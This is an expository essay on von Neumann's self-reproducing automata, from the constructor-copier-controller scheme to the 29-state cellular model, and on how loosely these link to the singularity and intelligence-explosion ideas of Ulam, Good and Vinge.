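# Von Neumann's self-replicating automata and the origins of the technological singularity

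## Background on automata, descriptions and kinds of growth

A self-replicating automaton is a machine, on paper or in hardware, that builds a working copy of itself. John von Neumann produced the first worked-out designs for one between 1948 and 1953. The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future beyond which technical change outruns human prediction or control, in most versions because people have built machines more intelligent than themselves. Popular histories often put the two on a single line, with von Neumann's machines at one end and runaway artificial intelligence at the other. There is a connection, but it is looser than that, and it is easy to lose sight of because four different claims travel together:

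- Machines can copy themselves.
- Machines can build machines more complex than themselves.
- Technical progress is accelerating.
- Intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, which will do the same in their turn (an "intelligence explosion").

None of these implies another. A machine could make identical copies of itself forever without improving. Progress could speed up for centuries with people doing all the inventing. A program that kept redesigning itself would not need to copy itself. The claim about complexity concerns what is possible, not how fast it happens, so a machine that took a thousand years to build a slightly better one would satisfy it.

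Four authors are central to this history. Von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, lectured on automata in 1948 and 1949 and left his main manuscript on them unfinished. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician and von Neumann's friend for 25 years, wrote the memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), which contains one sentence about an approaching "singularity" in human history. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium.

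Some accounts merge their claims. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline by lukeprog on the website LessWrong, credits von Neumann with coming "very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion" in 1949, based on a passage about machines building more complex machines. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, credits Good with the idea of the singularity as well as the intelligence explosion. Vinge also partly merged the claims, as the opening lines of his essay move from the acceleration of technical progress straight to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change.

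People feared that machines would succeed them before anyone had a theory of how that might happen. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), recounts that the writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony. Butler compared the development of machines to the evolution of species, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He argued that machines had gone from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern far faster than animals had ever changed. People were therefore "creating our own successors", he wrote, and would one day stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people.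 He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the letter. Commentators disagree about whether it supports or criticises Darwin, and two years later Butler was defending a quite different picture, in which machines are extra limbs of the human body. Butler admitted that he could not explain how machines would reproduce on their own. They depended on people for their offspring, and would until they grew reproductive organs "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive". Eighty-five years later von Neumann conceived a way for machines to reproduce, using ideas from mathematical logic rather than natural history.

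### Neurons as logic

An automaton is a machine, real or abstract, whose present state and input alone determine its next state, according to fixed rules. A coin turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then locks it again. Von Neumann wanted a single theory to cover both artificial automata, such as computers, and natural ones, such as nervous systems.

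In the second of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which make up part of von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he set out two ways into the subject. One starts with simple parts and asks what they can do in combination. The other starts with the behaviour of the whole machine and leaves the parts unspecified. (The wording of these lectures needs some caution. The recording no longer exists, the typescript had gaps, and the editor, Arthur Burks, rewrote a good deal of it.)

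The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts took the approach from parts in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), which replaced the real nerve cell with a much simpler one that either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its exciting inputs were active one time step earlier, but any active inhibiting input prevents it from firing. The only delay is the one step from neuron to neuron, and the wiring never changes.

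A neuron with two exciting inputs, A and B, computes "A or B" if one active input is enough to make it fire, and "A and B" if it needs both. If A excites the neuron and B inhibits it, the neuron computes "A and not B". Networks of such neurons can express any condition built from "and", "or" and "not", except that a network without loops cannot fire when nothing has stimulated it.

McCulloch and Pitts worked through an illusion of the skin as an example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and goes away produces a feeling of heat; held there longer, it feels cold, with no warmth beforehand. Their network has a heat receptor, a cold receptor, a "feels hot" neuron, a "feels cold" neuron and two helpers in between. "Feels cold" fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. "Feels hot" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor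 was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. Touch the cold receptor at step 0 only, and "feels hot" fires at step 3 while "feels cold" never does. Keep the cold on for a second step and "feels cold" fires at step 2. (Follow the rule further and a flash of heat also comes after the long cold touch ends. The network does exactly what the formula demands, whether or not the skin does.)

Von Neumann concluded from this that a network of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, and that drawing the network is no harder than writing the description. He cautioned that this doesn't show that brains work this way, that the features McCulloch and Pitts left out are unimportant, or that anyone can supply such a description. According to Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann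 also used the idealized neuron to work out the logical design of the EDVAC, an early stored-program computer.

### Turing's machine that imitates other machines

The approach from the whole comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing wanted to answer a question in logic, whether a mechanical method could settle every statement of a certain formal kind, and needed an exact definition of "mechanical". He based it on an automaton with a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

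One of Turing's examples prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, on every other square of a blank tape, and needs four states:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

For the purposes of logic, the table fully describes the machine. Turing then rewrote such tables in a uniform code of a few letters and replaced the letters with digits, so that each machine had its own whole number. The number for the machine above has 47 digits. Much of the later history depends on this step, because it allows one machine to read the description of another from a tape.

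Turing used it to define a universal machine, a single machine that can imitate any other. Call the imitated machine M. The universal machine starts with M's description at the head of its tape, then writes out a series of complete snapshots of M. Each snapshot records the contents of M's tape, the square M is scanning and M's state. To produce the next snapshot, the universal machine finds the line in the description that matches M's state and scanned symbol, and writes down the result. Von Neumann compared the description to a dictionary. Because the universal machine only has to look up instructions and carry them out, it can imitate machines far more complicated than itself.

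In the Illinois lecture, von Neumann took from Turing the point that a simple machine can make up for its simplicity with longer instructions. Below a certain level of complexity, however, no instructions will help, and at a definite, finite level the machine can suddenly do "anything that can be done by automata at all". This threshold concerns computing. Von Neumann went on to propose a similar complexity threshold for machines that build other machines, but that is a separate idea and needs its own argument.

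McCulloch and Pitts connected the two approaches at the end of their paper, where they remarked that a network of their neurons, given a tape and the means to read and move it, can compute exactly the same numbers as Turing's machines.

Turing's universality result does not guarantee speed, and a machine that writes out a full snapshot for each step of another machine will be slow. More importantly, a universal machine will imitate a better machine whose description is on its tape, but the theorem gives it no way to find that description. An intelligence explosion needs machines that can find such descriptions themselves.

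Turing also proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and always determine correctly whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. In von Neumann's version, one can build a device that does anything that can be done, but not a device that tells you whether it can be done. This limit applies to general methods, and many individual machines are still predictable, such as the one that prints 0, 1, 0, 1. The limit does not depend on one machine being more intelligent than another, so it is not an early form of Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence appears.

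### What a description costs

Von Neumann suspected that descriptions stop being short when machines get complicated enough. A triangle can be described as three straight lines joined at the ends, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with only the corners marked, and triangles that are just a patch of shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny part of what anyone can see. About a fifth of the brain handles vision, and von Neumann estimated that this fifth contains some two billion switching elements. The shortest complete description of visual resemblance might be the wiring diagram of that part of the brain.

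Von Neumann claimed that a theorem of Kurt Gödel supported this. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel guessed that it was the result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. That result shows that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism, but Gödel added that it implies nothing about the number of symbols. He thought the universal Turing machine was better evidence for von Neumann's conjecture. Since no general procedure can predict the machine's behaviour, a complete description of that behaviour would have to be an infinite list of cases, although the machine itself is finite and fairly small.

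A "description" of a machine can mean a list of its parts and connections or an account of everything it will ever do. The list's length is roughly proportional to the machine's complexity, while the account may be endless. Von Neumann's self-copying design puts only the parts list on the tape, which is one reason it can work.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Claims about machines copying and improving themselves are often described in terms of growth, but words like "explosive" and "accelerating" don't distinguish between kinds of growth that simple arithmetic can tell apart.

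Something that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024 (2 to the power 10) in ten years and by a little over a million in twenty. This is exponential growth. It is fast, but the quantity is finite at every date, and no date is special. Taylor and Dorin describe self-copying machines this way, with one machine becoming two, then four, eight and sixteen. If every machine takes the same time to build its copy and the raw materials hold out, the doubling time stays constant. The yearly increase keeps getting larger, and in that sense the growth "accelerates", as savings do at a fixed rate of interest.

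Now suppose that the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never reaches 2 however many are added, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The tenth takes about 17 hours. If the quantity starts at 1, its size at the end of each doubling is 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years. This gives 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three quarters. At t = 2 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and a growth curve that has one at a definite date has a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a real process that followed this curve for a while would have to depart from it before that date.

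Vinge expected something of this kind, with more intelligent entities creating still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. But shorter intervals alone don't guarantee that size becomes infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the size is still finite at every date.

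| Doublings completed | Growth factor | Years, if each takes 1 year | Years, if each takes half as long as the last | Years, if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1.999998 | 3.60 |

Growth in the last column is still very fast, with more than twelve thousand doublings in the first ten years. Over the first three doublings, it is also nearly impossible to distinguish from growth in the column beside it, which ends in a singularity. When there is a singularity, its date is very sensitive to the rate at which the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last, the value becomes infinite after ten years, compared with a hundred years at 99 per cent.

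## How a machine can build a copy of itself

It seems that a machine must be more complicated than any machine it builds, because it has to contain a complete description of its product as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. Von Neumann raised this puzzle in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave on 20 September 1948 to the brain researchers at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena.

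In a manuscript written in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann calculated how much space a machine's plan of itself would need. The machines occupy rectangles of square cells on a grid, and his way of writing out a plan took at least two cells for every cell of the machine, plus twelve. A machine of 100 by 100 cells therefore needs a plan of at least 20,012 cells but has only 10,000 cells to hold it. Putting the plan beside the machine doesn't help if the plan must also describe itself. Machine and plan together take up 30,012 cells, which would need a plan of at least 60,036. Making the plan larger doesn't solve the problem, because the added cells must be described too.

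Von Neumann's way out was a machine with a description of everything except the description.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, that is, the instructions for building it, coded on a tape. The design has three working units:

- A, the constructor, takes any tape φ(X) and builds X from a supply of parts.
- B, the copier, takes any tape and duplicates it, whatever is on it.
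- C, the controller, switches A and B on in turn, attaches a copy of the tape to the new machine and cuts the two loose.

None of A, B and C can reproduce on its own. A needs a tape to build anything, B makes only tapes, and C does little more than start the other two. A resembles Turing's universal machine, but it produces machines instead of marks on paper. It can build things bigger than itself, but a bigger product needs a longer tape, which someone has to supply.

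If A+B+C is given the description of a lathe, it produces a lathe with that description attached, but it has not yet reproduced itself. X can be any machine that A is able to build, including A+B+C. When the tape holds φ(A+B+C), the machine produces another A+B+C with φ(A+B+C) attached, which is a copy of both the original machine and its description.

| Stage | What happens | What exists afterwards |
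|---|---|---|
| Start | | A+B+C with one tape, φ(A+B+C) |
| 1 | C starts B, which turns the tape into three copies | A+B+C and three tapes |
| 2 | C starts A, which builds a machine from one tape and uses the tape up | Two machines A+B+C and two tapes |
| 3 | C attaches one tape to the new machine and cuts it loose | Two machines A+B+C, each with its own tape |

In the Illinois lectures of 1949, von Neumann had the copier B make only two copies of the tape, which leaves the parent without one and unable to reproduce again. Burks, his editor, pointed out that making a third copy fixes this. In the Hixon lecture, the constructor A builds first, B copies afterwards, and neither step uses up the tape. Building and copying can happen in either order, provided there is a tape for each job.

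The design looks circular because C handles a description that includes C. Von Neumann answered that he had specified A, B and C to work for any X before choosing a particular X. Someone can therefore build A+B+C first, write the finished machine's description, φ(A+B+C), on a tape, and insert the tape into a slot in A. The description includes the slot but not the tape, and inserting the tape changes nothing in A+B+C, so the description stays correct.

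A builds the offspring's body by following the instructions on the tape, and B copies the tape mark for mark, whether or not the marks mean anything. In the grid example, 20,012 cells describe the 10,000-cell machine, and B can copy those cells without a description of them. B also stays the same size however long the tape is, and von Neumann identified this as the step that overcomes the rule about builders and products. Taylor and Dorin, in their chapter *From Idea to Reality*, compare the arrangement to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

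The scheme depends mostly on A, and in both lectures von Neumann did little more than assure his audience that such a machine posed no difficulty in principle. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) relay a warning from Barry McMullin, an engineer who works on artificial evolution, that a "universal" constructor is universal only for some class of machines made from some list of parts, and that ensuring the constructor itself belongs to that class isn't trivial. If A contains a single component that it cannot install, the scheme fails at the first attempt. Copying alone also requires far less than universality, since a constructor that could build only A+B+C would be enough. Von Neumann later supplied much of the missing detail for a grid whose cells can each be in one of 29 states.

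### Why the machine does not copy itself directly

A machine could try to copy itself without a description, by examining itself part by part and building what it found. In the Illinois lectures von Neumann considered a machine tool that could inspect any object, list its parts and connections, and then make another. He called this "quite close to self-reproduction", since the tool could also copy itself. He preferred to start from a description because the parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been listed. A description in the form of a chain is much easier to work from, because the machine can follow it link by link.

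By the time of the manuscript, von Neumann had a more serious objection to copying a machine by inspecting it directly. To find out what state a part is in, the inspector has to stimulate it and watch how it responds. In an active machine, the stimulus may spread and alter other parts before the inspector reaches them, leaving no fixed original to copy. A tape avoids this problem because it is static. He also thought it very likely that no machine could copy another without having its description, because it would probably run into logical paradoxes of self-reference.

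That last suspicion was too strong. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp pointed out in *Who Needs Genomes?* (2001) that a program can look at any location in a computer's memory without disturbing it. The number of dimensions, which limits what a physical inspector can reach without taking things apart, therefore doesn't matter. In Tierra, a software world where small programs compete for memory, the programs reproduce simply by copying themselves.

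The tape can even be a handicap in such a world. For *Von Neumann Redux* (2011), McMullin and Hasegawa wrote a program on von Neumann's plan, with a description and a table for decoding it. They released it in Avida, another software world, where programs compete and copying introduces random errors. Fairly quickly, its descendants turned into programs that copied themselves directly, and these took over because they skipped decoding. A single mutation could be enough to cause the change, which surprised the experimenters. Self-copying is very easy in Avida, where a program can do it with 15 instructions. Von Neumann's design makes more sense where inspecting a working machine is difficult or destructive, as it is for most complicated objects in the physical world.

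### Parts floating in a reservoir

In 1948 von Neumann pictured A, B and C as assemblies floating among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks named this the kinematic model because it deals with movement, contact and joining but leaves out force and energy. The fullest account of the parts comes from three lectures von Neumann gave to a small group of friends in Princeton in June 1948. Burks pieced it together from the listeners' notes and memories, and he wasn't sure the list of eight parts was complete.

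| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stimulus organ | Passes on a signal if any input is active ("p or q") |
| Coincidence organ | Passes on a signal if both inputs are active ("p and q") |
| Inhibitory organ | Passes on one signal unless another blocks it ("p and not q") |
| Stimuli producer | Supplies signals |
| Rigid member | Serves as a girder and carries no signals |
| Fusing organ | Welds two parts together when stimulated |
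| Cutting organ | Undoes a weld when stimulated |
| Muscle | Shrinks to zero length when stimulated and is otherwise rigid |

The organs for "or", "and" and "and not" perform the same logical operations as the idealized neurons of McCulloch and Pitts, so the machine can make any decision that its instructions call for. The other parts let it act on the decision. To find the parts it needs, the machine puts out two probes and tests whatever bumps into them. It can tell a stimulus organ from a girder because only the stimulus organ transmits a signal, and it can identify a muscle because the muscle contracts.

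In Burks's reconstruction, the machine joins two girders by laying one muscle between their ends and another from one of those ends to the tip of a fusing organ. Both muscles contract, pulling the two ends and the tip together, and the fusing organ welds the girders. The muscles then return to their normal length. Von Neumann doesn't seem to have discussed how a muscle takes hold of a girder or lets go of it.

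The tape is a chain of girders. A side girder attached at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0, so the machine writes by welding and erases by cutting. B can therefore make new tapes from the same reservoir that A uses for new machines, as the scheme requires.

Von Neumann warned that a model of self-replication misses the problem if its parts are too large or too small. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, they already have the abilities that the model is meant to explain. If they are single atoms or molecules, the work gets stuck in quantum mechanics and chemistry before it reaches any question about organization. He knew of no rigorous rule for the right size, only common sense, which suggested a dozen or so simple kinds of part, each with one job. In the Hixon lecture, he added that the list could be reduced to a single kind by giving it enough functions, so the number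 of kinds means little by itself.

The earliest experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher who later used von Neumann's computer in Princeton, show how using larger parts changes the question. Taylor and Dorin describe how he worked on graph paper with a strip of squares, some of them holding whole numbers. At each step, a number *n* placed a copy of itself *n* squares along. This was a reasonable way to study evolution, Barricelli's aim, but it could not explain how to assemble a reproducing thing from parts that don't reproduce, because the rules let every part reproduce.

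Von Neumann chose not to explain how real molecules come to make up the machine's parts, or why the parts of living things have the sizes they do. He admitted that this choice threw out half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half". He also left out fuel, though he thought of adding a battery to the list of parts later. Taylor and Dorin add that nothing in the design repairs damage. The kinematic model is an argument about organization and is far from a blueprint that an engineer could follow.

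### Changes that the offspring inherit

Suppose now that the tape describes one more machine, D, which can be anything that doesn't interfere with A, B and C. Fed with φ(A+B+C+D), the system A+B+C produces A+B+C+D with a tape φ(A+B+C+D), and from then on D appears in every generation. (In the Hixon lecture the letters differ: D stands for A+B+C together, and the extra machine is F.)

D might be an arm three girders long. A random knock could alter one mark in the part of the tape that describes D, so that the tape now specifies a longer arm, D′, with four girders.

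| Generation | Machine | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | A+B+C+D | φ(A+B+C+D′) |
| Child | A+B+C+D′ | φ(A+B+C+D′) |
| Grandchild | A+B+C+D′ | φ(A+B+C+D′) |

If a knock alters the parent's tape so that it describes a long arm instead of a short one, the parent keeps its short arm because it is already built. Its constructor follows the altered tape and gives the child a long arm, and its copier gives the child a copy of that tape. The child then builds a long-armed grandchild in the same way. If the knock had bent the parent's arm but left the tape unchanged, the child's arm would have been normal.

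Von Neumann worked out how the effect of a random change depends on where it occurs. A change to A, B or C in the parent's own body usually stops it from reproducing, and he called this lethal. If the change is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the parent can still produce a child, but the child's machinery is faulty and it can't reproduce. Only a change in the description of D produces a new type that passes the change on to its offspring. Most of a simple machine's description would cover A, B and C, so most random changes would eventually stop reproduction, much as most mutations with a visible effect in nature are harmful.

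Von Neumann's definition of self-reproduction required that a system also be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit. Without this requirement, a growing crystal would count as self-reproducing because it makes more of the same crystal, "yet nobody is willing to award" it the distinction. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) concludes that von Neumann was looking for the logical requirements of evolution by natural selection and wasn't trying to show how machines could copy themselves at all. This corrects a common reading but goes a little too far, because von Neumann presented the copying machine as a result worth having and brought in the crystal as a difficulty about definitions after he had finished building the machine.

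A change to the description of the constructor may not always end the line. In the lecture, von Neumann said without qualification that the next generation will be sterile, but in the manuscript he wrote only "presumably sterile". McMullin and colleagues tested this in Tierra. They gave the ancestral program a description in which each instruction stood for a different one, according to a lookup table that was itself part of the description. If the table mutates, the child uses the new version to decode a description written for the old one. This should usually produce nonsense, but some lineages with changed tables went on to reproduce accurately. The original ancestor could not rebuild a distant descendant from the descendant's description, which confirmed that the code had changed. The recodings were too simple to make much difference to what could evolve, but they show that a line can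 survive a change to its constructor.

Changes to the tape can also be deliberate. Near the end of the manuscript's opening chapter, von Neumann remarked that one could easily include devices that alter the machine's own description in response to what has happened to it, so that its experience would affect its descendants. This is the closest his writing on the scheme comes to a machine that redesigns its successors. He called it a step in the right direction and said that it would need much more analysis. The scheme does not ensure that such alterations are improvements.

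### The comparison with DNA

Von Neumann himself compared the machine's parts to biology in the Hixon lecture, saying that the tape does roughly the job of a gene and that B performs "the fundamental act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material". Oswald Avery and two colleagues had identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information in 1944, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish its structure until 1953, and biologists took until about 1960 to work out how cells decode DNA.

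Freitas and Merkle compare the scheme to a cell. DNA corresponds to the tape. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, correspond to A, with help from other molecules. The enzymes that duplicate DNA correspond to B, and the molecules that switch genes on and off correspond to C. They add that the match is incomplete. It is loosest for C, because a cell has no single unit that runs the copying and the building in turn.

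The comparison holds best for the double use of the tape. A cell translates its DNA into proteins and separately copies the DNA without translating it. Offspring inherit changes in the DNA but not damage to a protein. McMullin and Hasegawa stress that DNA, like the tape, also describes the machinery that decodes it, since the molecules that carry out the genetic code are themselves products of genes written in that code. This would explain why the code hardly varies among living things. A change in it alters the meaning of every gene at once, like von Neumann's fatal changes to the description of A.

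A tape alone in the reservoir would build nothing, because φ(A), in von Neumann's notation, is only a description of the machine A. It takes a constructor to carry out the description. Chromosomes likewise contain a description of the means of building an organism, but not the means themselves. In his book *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called the chromosomes "law code and executive power" in one. The biologist Sydney Brenner singled this out as Schrödinger's fundamental error in a 1994 interview, excerpted in Web of Stories' *Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right*.

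Von Neumann's tape has to specify more than a gene does. It gives complete instructions for the machine, whereas he suspected that a gene contains only "general pointers, general cues". He thought that nobody would really understand natural reproduction without finding out how organisms manage with so little. Part of the answer is that, as Rocha explains, a gene specifies only a string of amino acids, which physical forces then fold into a working protein without further instructions. Cells also grow and divide while running, and each daughter cell starts with working ribosomes from its mother, whereas von Neumann's machine builds an inert copy of itself and then switches it on.

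Despite the resemblance, von Neumann's scheme played no known part in the discovery of DNA's structure. Brenner said in Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication* that a historian relying only on the published papers would conclude that Watson and Crick depended on von Neumann, when neither side knew anything about the other. The chemist Linus Pauling spoke at the Hixon Symposium and so presumably heard the lecture, but he never connected it with his later work on DNA. Brenner had read the lecture in early 1952, but he said that he too missed the connection until he saw the model of DNA. By his account in Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, the lecture had no impact on biologists. These are one man's memories after four decades.

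## The cellular automaton that carried out the design

Von Neumann gave up the floating parts because anyone studying a machine that has to find, grip and join objects in real space must work through a lot of geometry before reaching its logic. He wanted to leave out geometry, mechanics, physics and chemistry as far as possible at first, and to bring them back later in about that order. While discussing the floating model with him, Ulam suggested using a space divided into cells instead, which would be easier to treat mathematically.

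Such a space is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. All the cells update together, by one rule based on the states of neighbouring cells. The cells don't move, so a machine puts a part somewhere by sending signals that switch the cell there from a dormant state to a working one. Moving an object is harder because, as Burks points out, the only way to do it is to build a copy in the new place and destroy the original.

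Freitas and Merkle date Ulam's suggestion to the late 1940s, and Ulam mentioned in a 1950 paper that he and von Neumann had considered a framework of this kind. Von Neumann first imagined the cells in three dimensions. His colleague Herman Goldstine recalled that von Neumann bought the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find to model them. Goldstine and the engineer Julian Bigelow then showed him that two dimensions were enough.

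According to his widow Klara, von Neumann started the manuscript in late September 1952 and worked on it until the middle or end of 1953. He presented the model in a lecture at Princeton in March 1953. He meant to follow it with two more models, one whose cells tire like nerve cells and one in a continuous medium governed by equations like those for diffusion, but he wrote neither. The manuscript breaks off before the unit that handles the tape is complete.

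### What a cell can do

The grid is infinite, and each square cell responds only to the four cells that share an edge with it. Time advances in discrete steps. At the start, all but a finite number of cells are blank, and a blank cell with only blank neighbours stays blank.

| Kind of state | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Fills unused space and insulates working parts |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries ordinary pulses in one of four directions |
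| Special transmission | 8 | Carries special pulses in one of four directions |
| Confluent | 4 | Combines, splits and delays pulses |
| Intermediate construction | 8 | Occurs briefly while a blank cell is turning into a part |

A transmission cell points in one direction, like an arrow, and a row of these cells makes a wire. Each cell accepts a pulse from any of its other three sides and passes it on one step later. Each kind of transmission cell has eight states because it can point in four directions and be either quiet or carrying a pulse. One incoming pulse is enough to make a cell send a pulse, so a cell with two inputs computes "or".

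A confluent cell computes "and". It responds only if all the ordinary arrows pointing at it are carrying pulses. It sends its output to every neighbouring arrow that doesn't point back at it, so it can also split one wire into several. Its output takes two steps, so it must store both whether it is active now and whether it will be active next, which takes four states.

An ordinary pulse changes a special arrow into a blank cell, and a special pulse does the same to an ordinary arrow or a confluent cell. Confluent cells convert ordinary pulses into special ones, so a machine can do all its calculations with ordinary pulses and produce special ones when it needs them.

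No cell computes "not". A "not" cell would send out a pulse whenever it received none, so a half-built machine containing one could start running and interfere with its own construction. Von Neumann therefore used only parts that stay silent until stimulated. A machine can still get the effect of "not" by destroying a cell in one of its own wires to block a signal, then rebuilding the cell.

### Turning a blank cell into a part

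A blank cell can become any of nine parts: four ordinary arrows, four special arrows or a confluent cell. One pulse activates it, and each time step after that supplies one binary digit, with a pulse for 1 and no pulse for 0. Three digits give only eight codes, so von Neumann split 000 into 0000 and 0001 to get a ninth. The code 0000 produces an ordinary arrow pointing right, 010 an ordinary arrow pointing down, 011 a special arrow pointing right and 111 a confluent cell. Eight intermediate states record the digits received so far, which can be none, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 or 000.

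In an example that Burks added to the 1966 edition of von Neumann's manuscript, a small loop of cells sends out the sequence 10000 again and again. The blank cell next to it changes like this:

| Step | Arriving at the cell | State of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulse | Blank |
| 2 | Nothing | Activated, no digits yet |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 00 |
| 5 | Nothing | 000 |
| 6 | Pulse | Arrow pointing right, quiet |
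| 7 | Nothing | Arrow pointing right, carrying a pulse |

By step 6 the cell is a wire, so the pulse that arrives then passes through it and activates the next blank cell. The same thing happens there, and the wire grows to the right by one cell every six steps, forever. The absence of a pulse is also part of the code, so the timing has to be exact.

A machine that builds at a distance also has to clear away the wire it used. An ordinary pulse travels along an ordinary wire without erasing it, so the grid needs two kinds of pulse. Burks worked through an example where a machine builds a confluent cell at the end of a three-cell path and then erases the path. In the table, → and ↓ are ordinary arrows and ⇒ is a special one.

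| Pulses sent | Steps | The three path cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 10000, 10000, 1010, 1111 | 18 | → → ↓ |
| Special: 1, 1011, 1, 1011, 1 | 11 | ⇒ ⇒ blank |
| Ordinary: 1, 10000, 1 | 7 | → blank blank |
| Special: 1 | 1 | blank blank blank |

The first row builds the path and then, with 1111, the confluent cell beyond it. In the second row, a special pulse destroys the nearest arrow, and the sequence 1011 rebuilds it as a special arrow. The machine can then do the same to the next cell and erase the last one. The remaining pulses erase the other two. Placing one cell and erasing the path takes 37 steps.

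### From the tape to the offspring

The complete machine follows the scheme of constructor, copier and controller, with the description on a tape. The tape is a row of cells in which an ordinary arrow pointing down stands for 1 and a blank cell for 0. To read a cell, the machine sends the sequence 10101 through it. If the cell is an arrow, all five digits come out. If it is blank, only the final 1 comes out, because the cell absorbs 1010, the sequence that turns a blank cell into an arrow pointing down.

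Reading therefore leaves an arrow in the cell even if it was blank before, so the machine has to restore the blanks. The reading wire is a loop that runs out along one side of the tape, through the cell being read, and back along the other side. After each reading, the machine makes the loop one cell longer or shorter and puts the correct digit back.

In Burks's description, the tape begins with the position, width and height of the new machine, followed by the state of every cell in it. A control unit reads these and extends a constructing arm, a double wire with one ordinary and one special line, each able to destroy and rebuild the other. The arm goes to the top of the site and reaches across two rows of blank cells. As it draws back, it completes two cells at each move. It then drops down two rows and repeats this until the rectangle is complete.

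Next, the machine copies its tape and attaches the copy to the offspring. This needs no new method, since a tape is an object one cell wide made of two kinds of cell. Finally, a single pulse into the offspring's lower left corner starts it.

The constructor is universal in the sense that it can build any finite arrangement of blank cells, quiet arrows and quiet confluent cells. It can therefore build itself, because it is such an arrangement before it receives its starting pulse. It can't build many other arrangements. For example, no machine can build a cell in an intermediate state that is surrounded by quiet confluent cells. Confluent cells can't activate a blank cell and the intermediate state lasts only one step, so the pattern can exist only if someone puts it there at the start.

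### Finishing the design and running it

Burks finished the design in a final chapter of the 1966 book. That chapter sets out the constructing arm, although Freitas and Merkle credit the arm to von Neumann. The proof that this grid contains a self-reproducing machine is therefore partly Burks's work, but the states, the rule and most of the smaller components are von Neumann's.

Burks also had to repair the manuscript, which was a first draft with mistakes that carried over from one component to the next. For example, von Neumann assumed certain decoders were 7 cells high when they needed 10 or 11. A column he calculated at 239 cells came to more than 300, which made his later figures for sizes and delays wrong. Burks reported that all the errors could be corrected. In his corrected version, the unit that controls the tape is 547 cells high and 87 wide, or 47,589 cells in total.

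The mathematician John Kemeny wrote up the Princeton lectures in a magazine article in 1955, when no complete design existed. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he estimated the size of the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells. A single reproduction would need twice that, far more than computers of the time could simulate. Time is as much of an obstacle as space. A pulse travels one cell per step, so reading the hundredth cell of the tape takes at least 200 steps, out and back. The time to read a whole tape grows with the square of its length, and reading a tape of 100,000 cells once takes at least ten billion steps.

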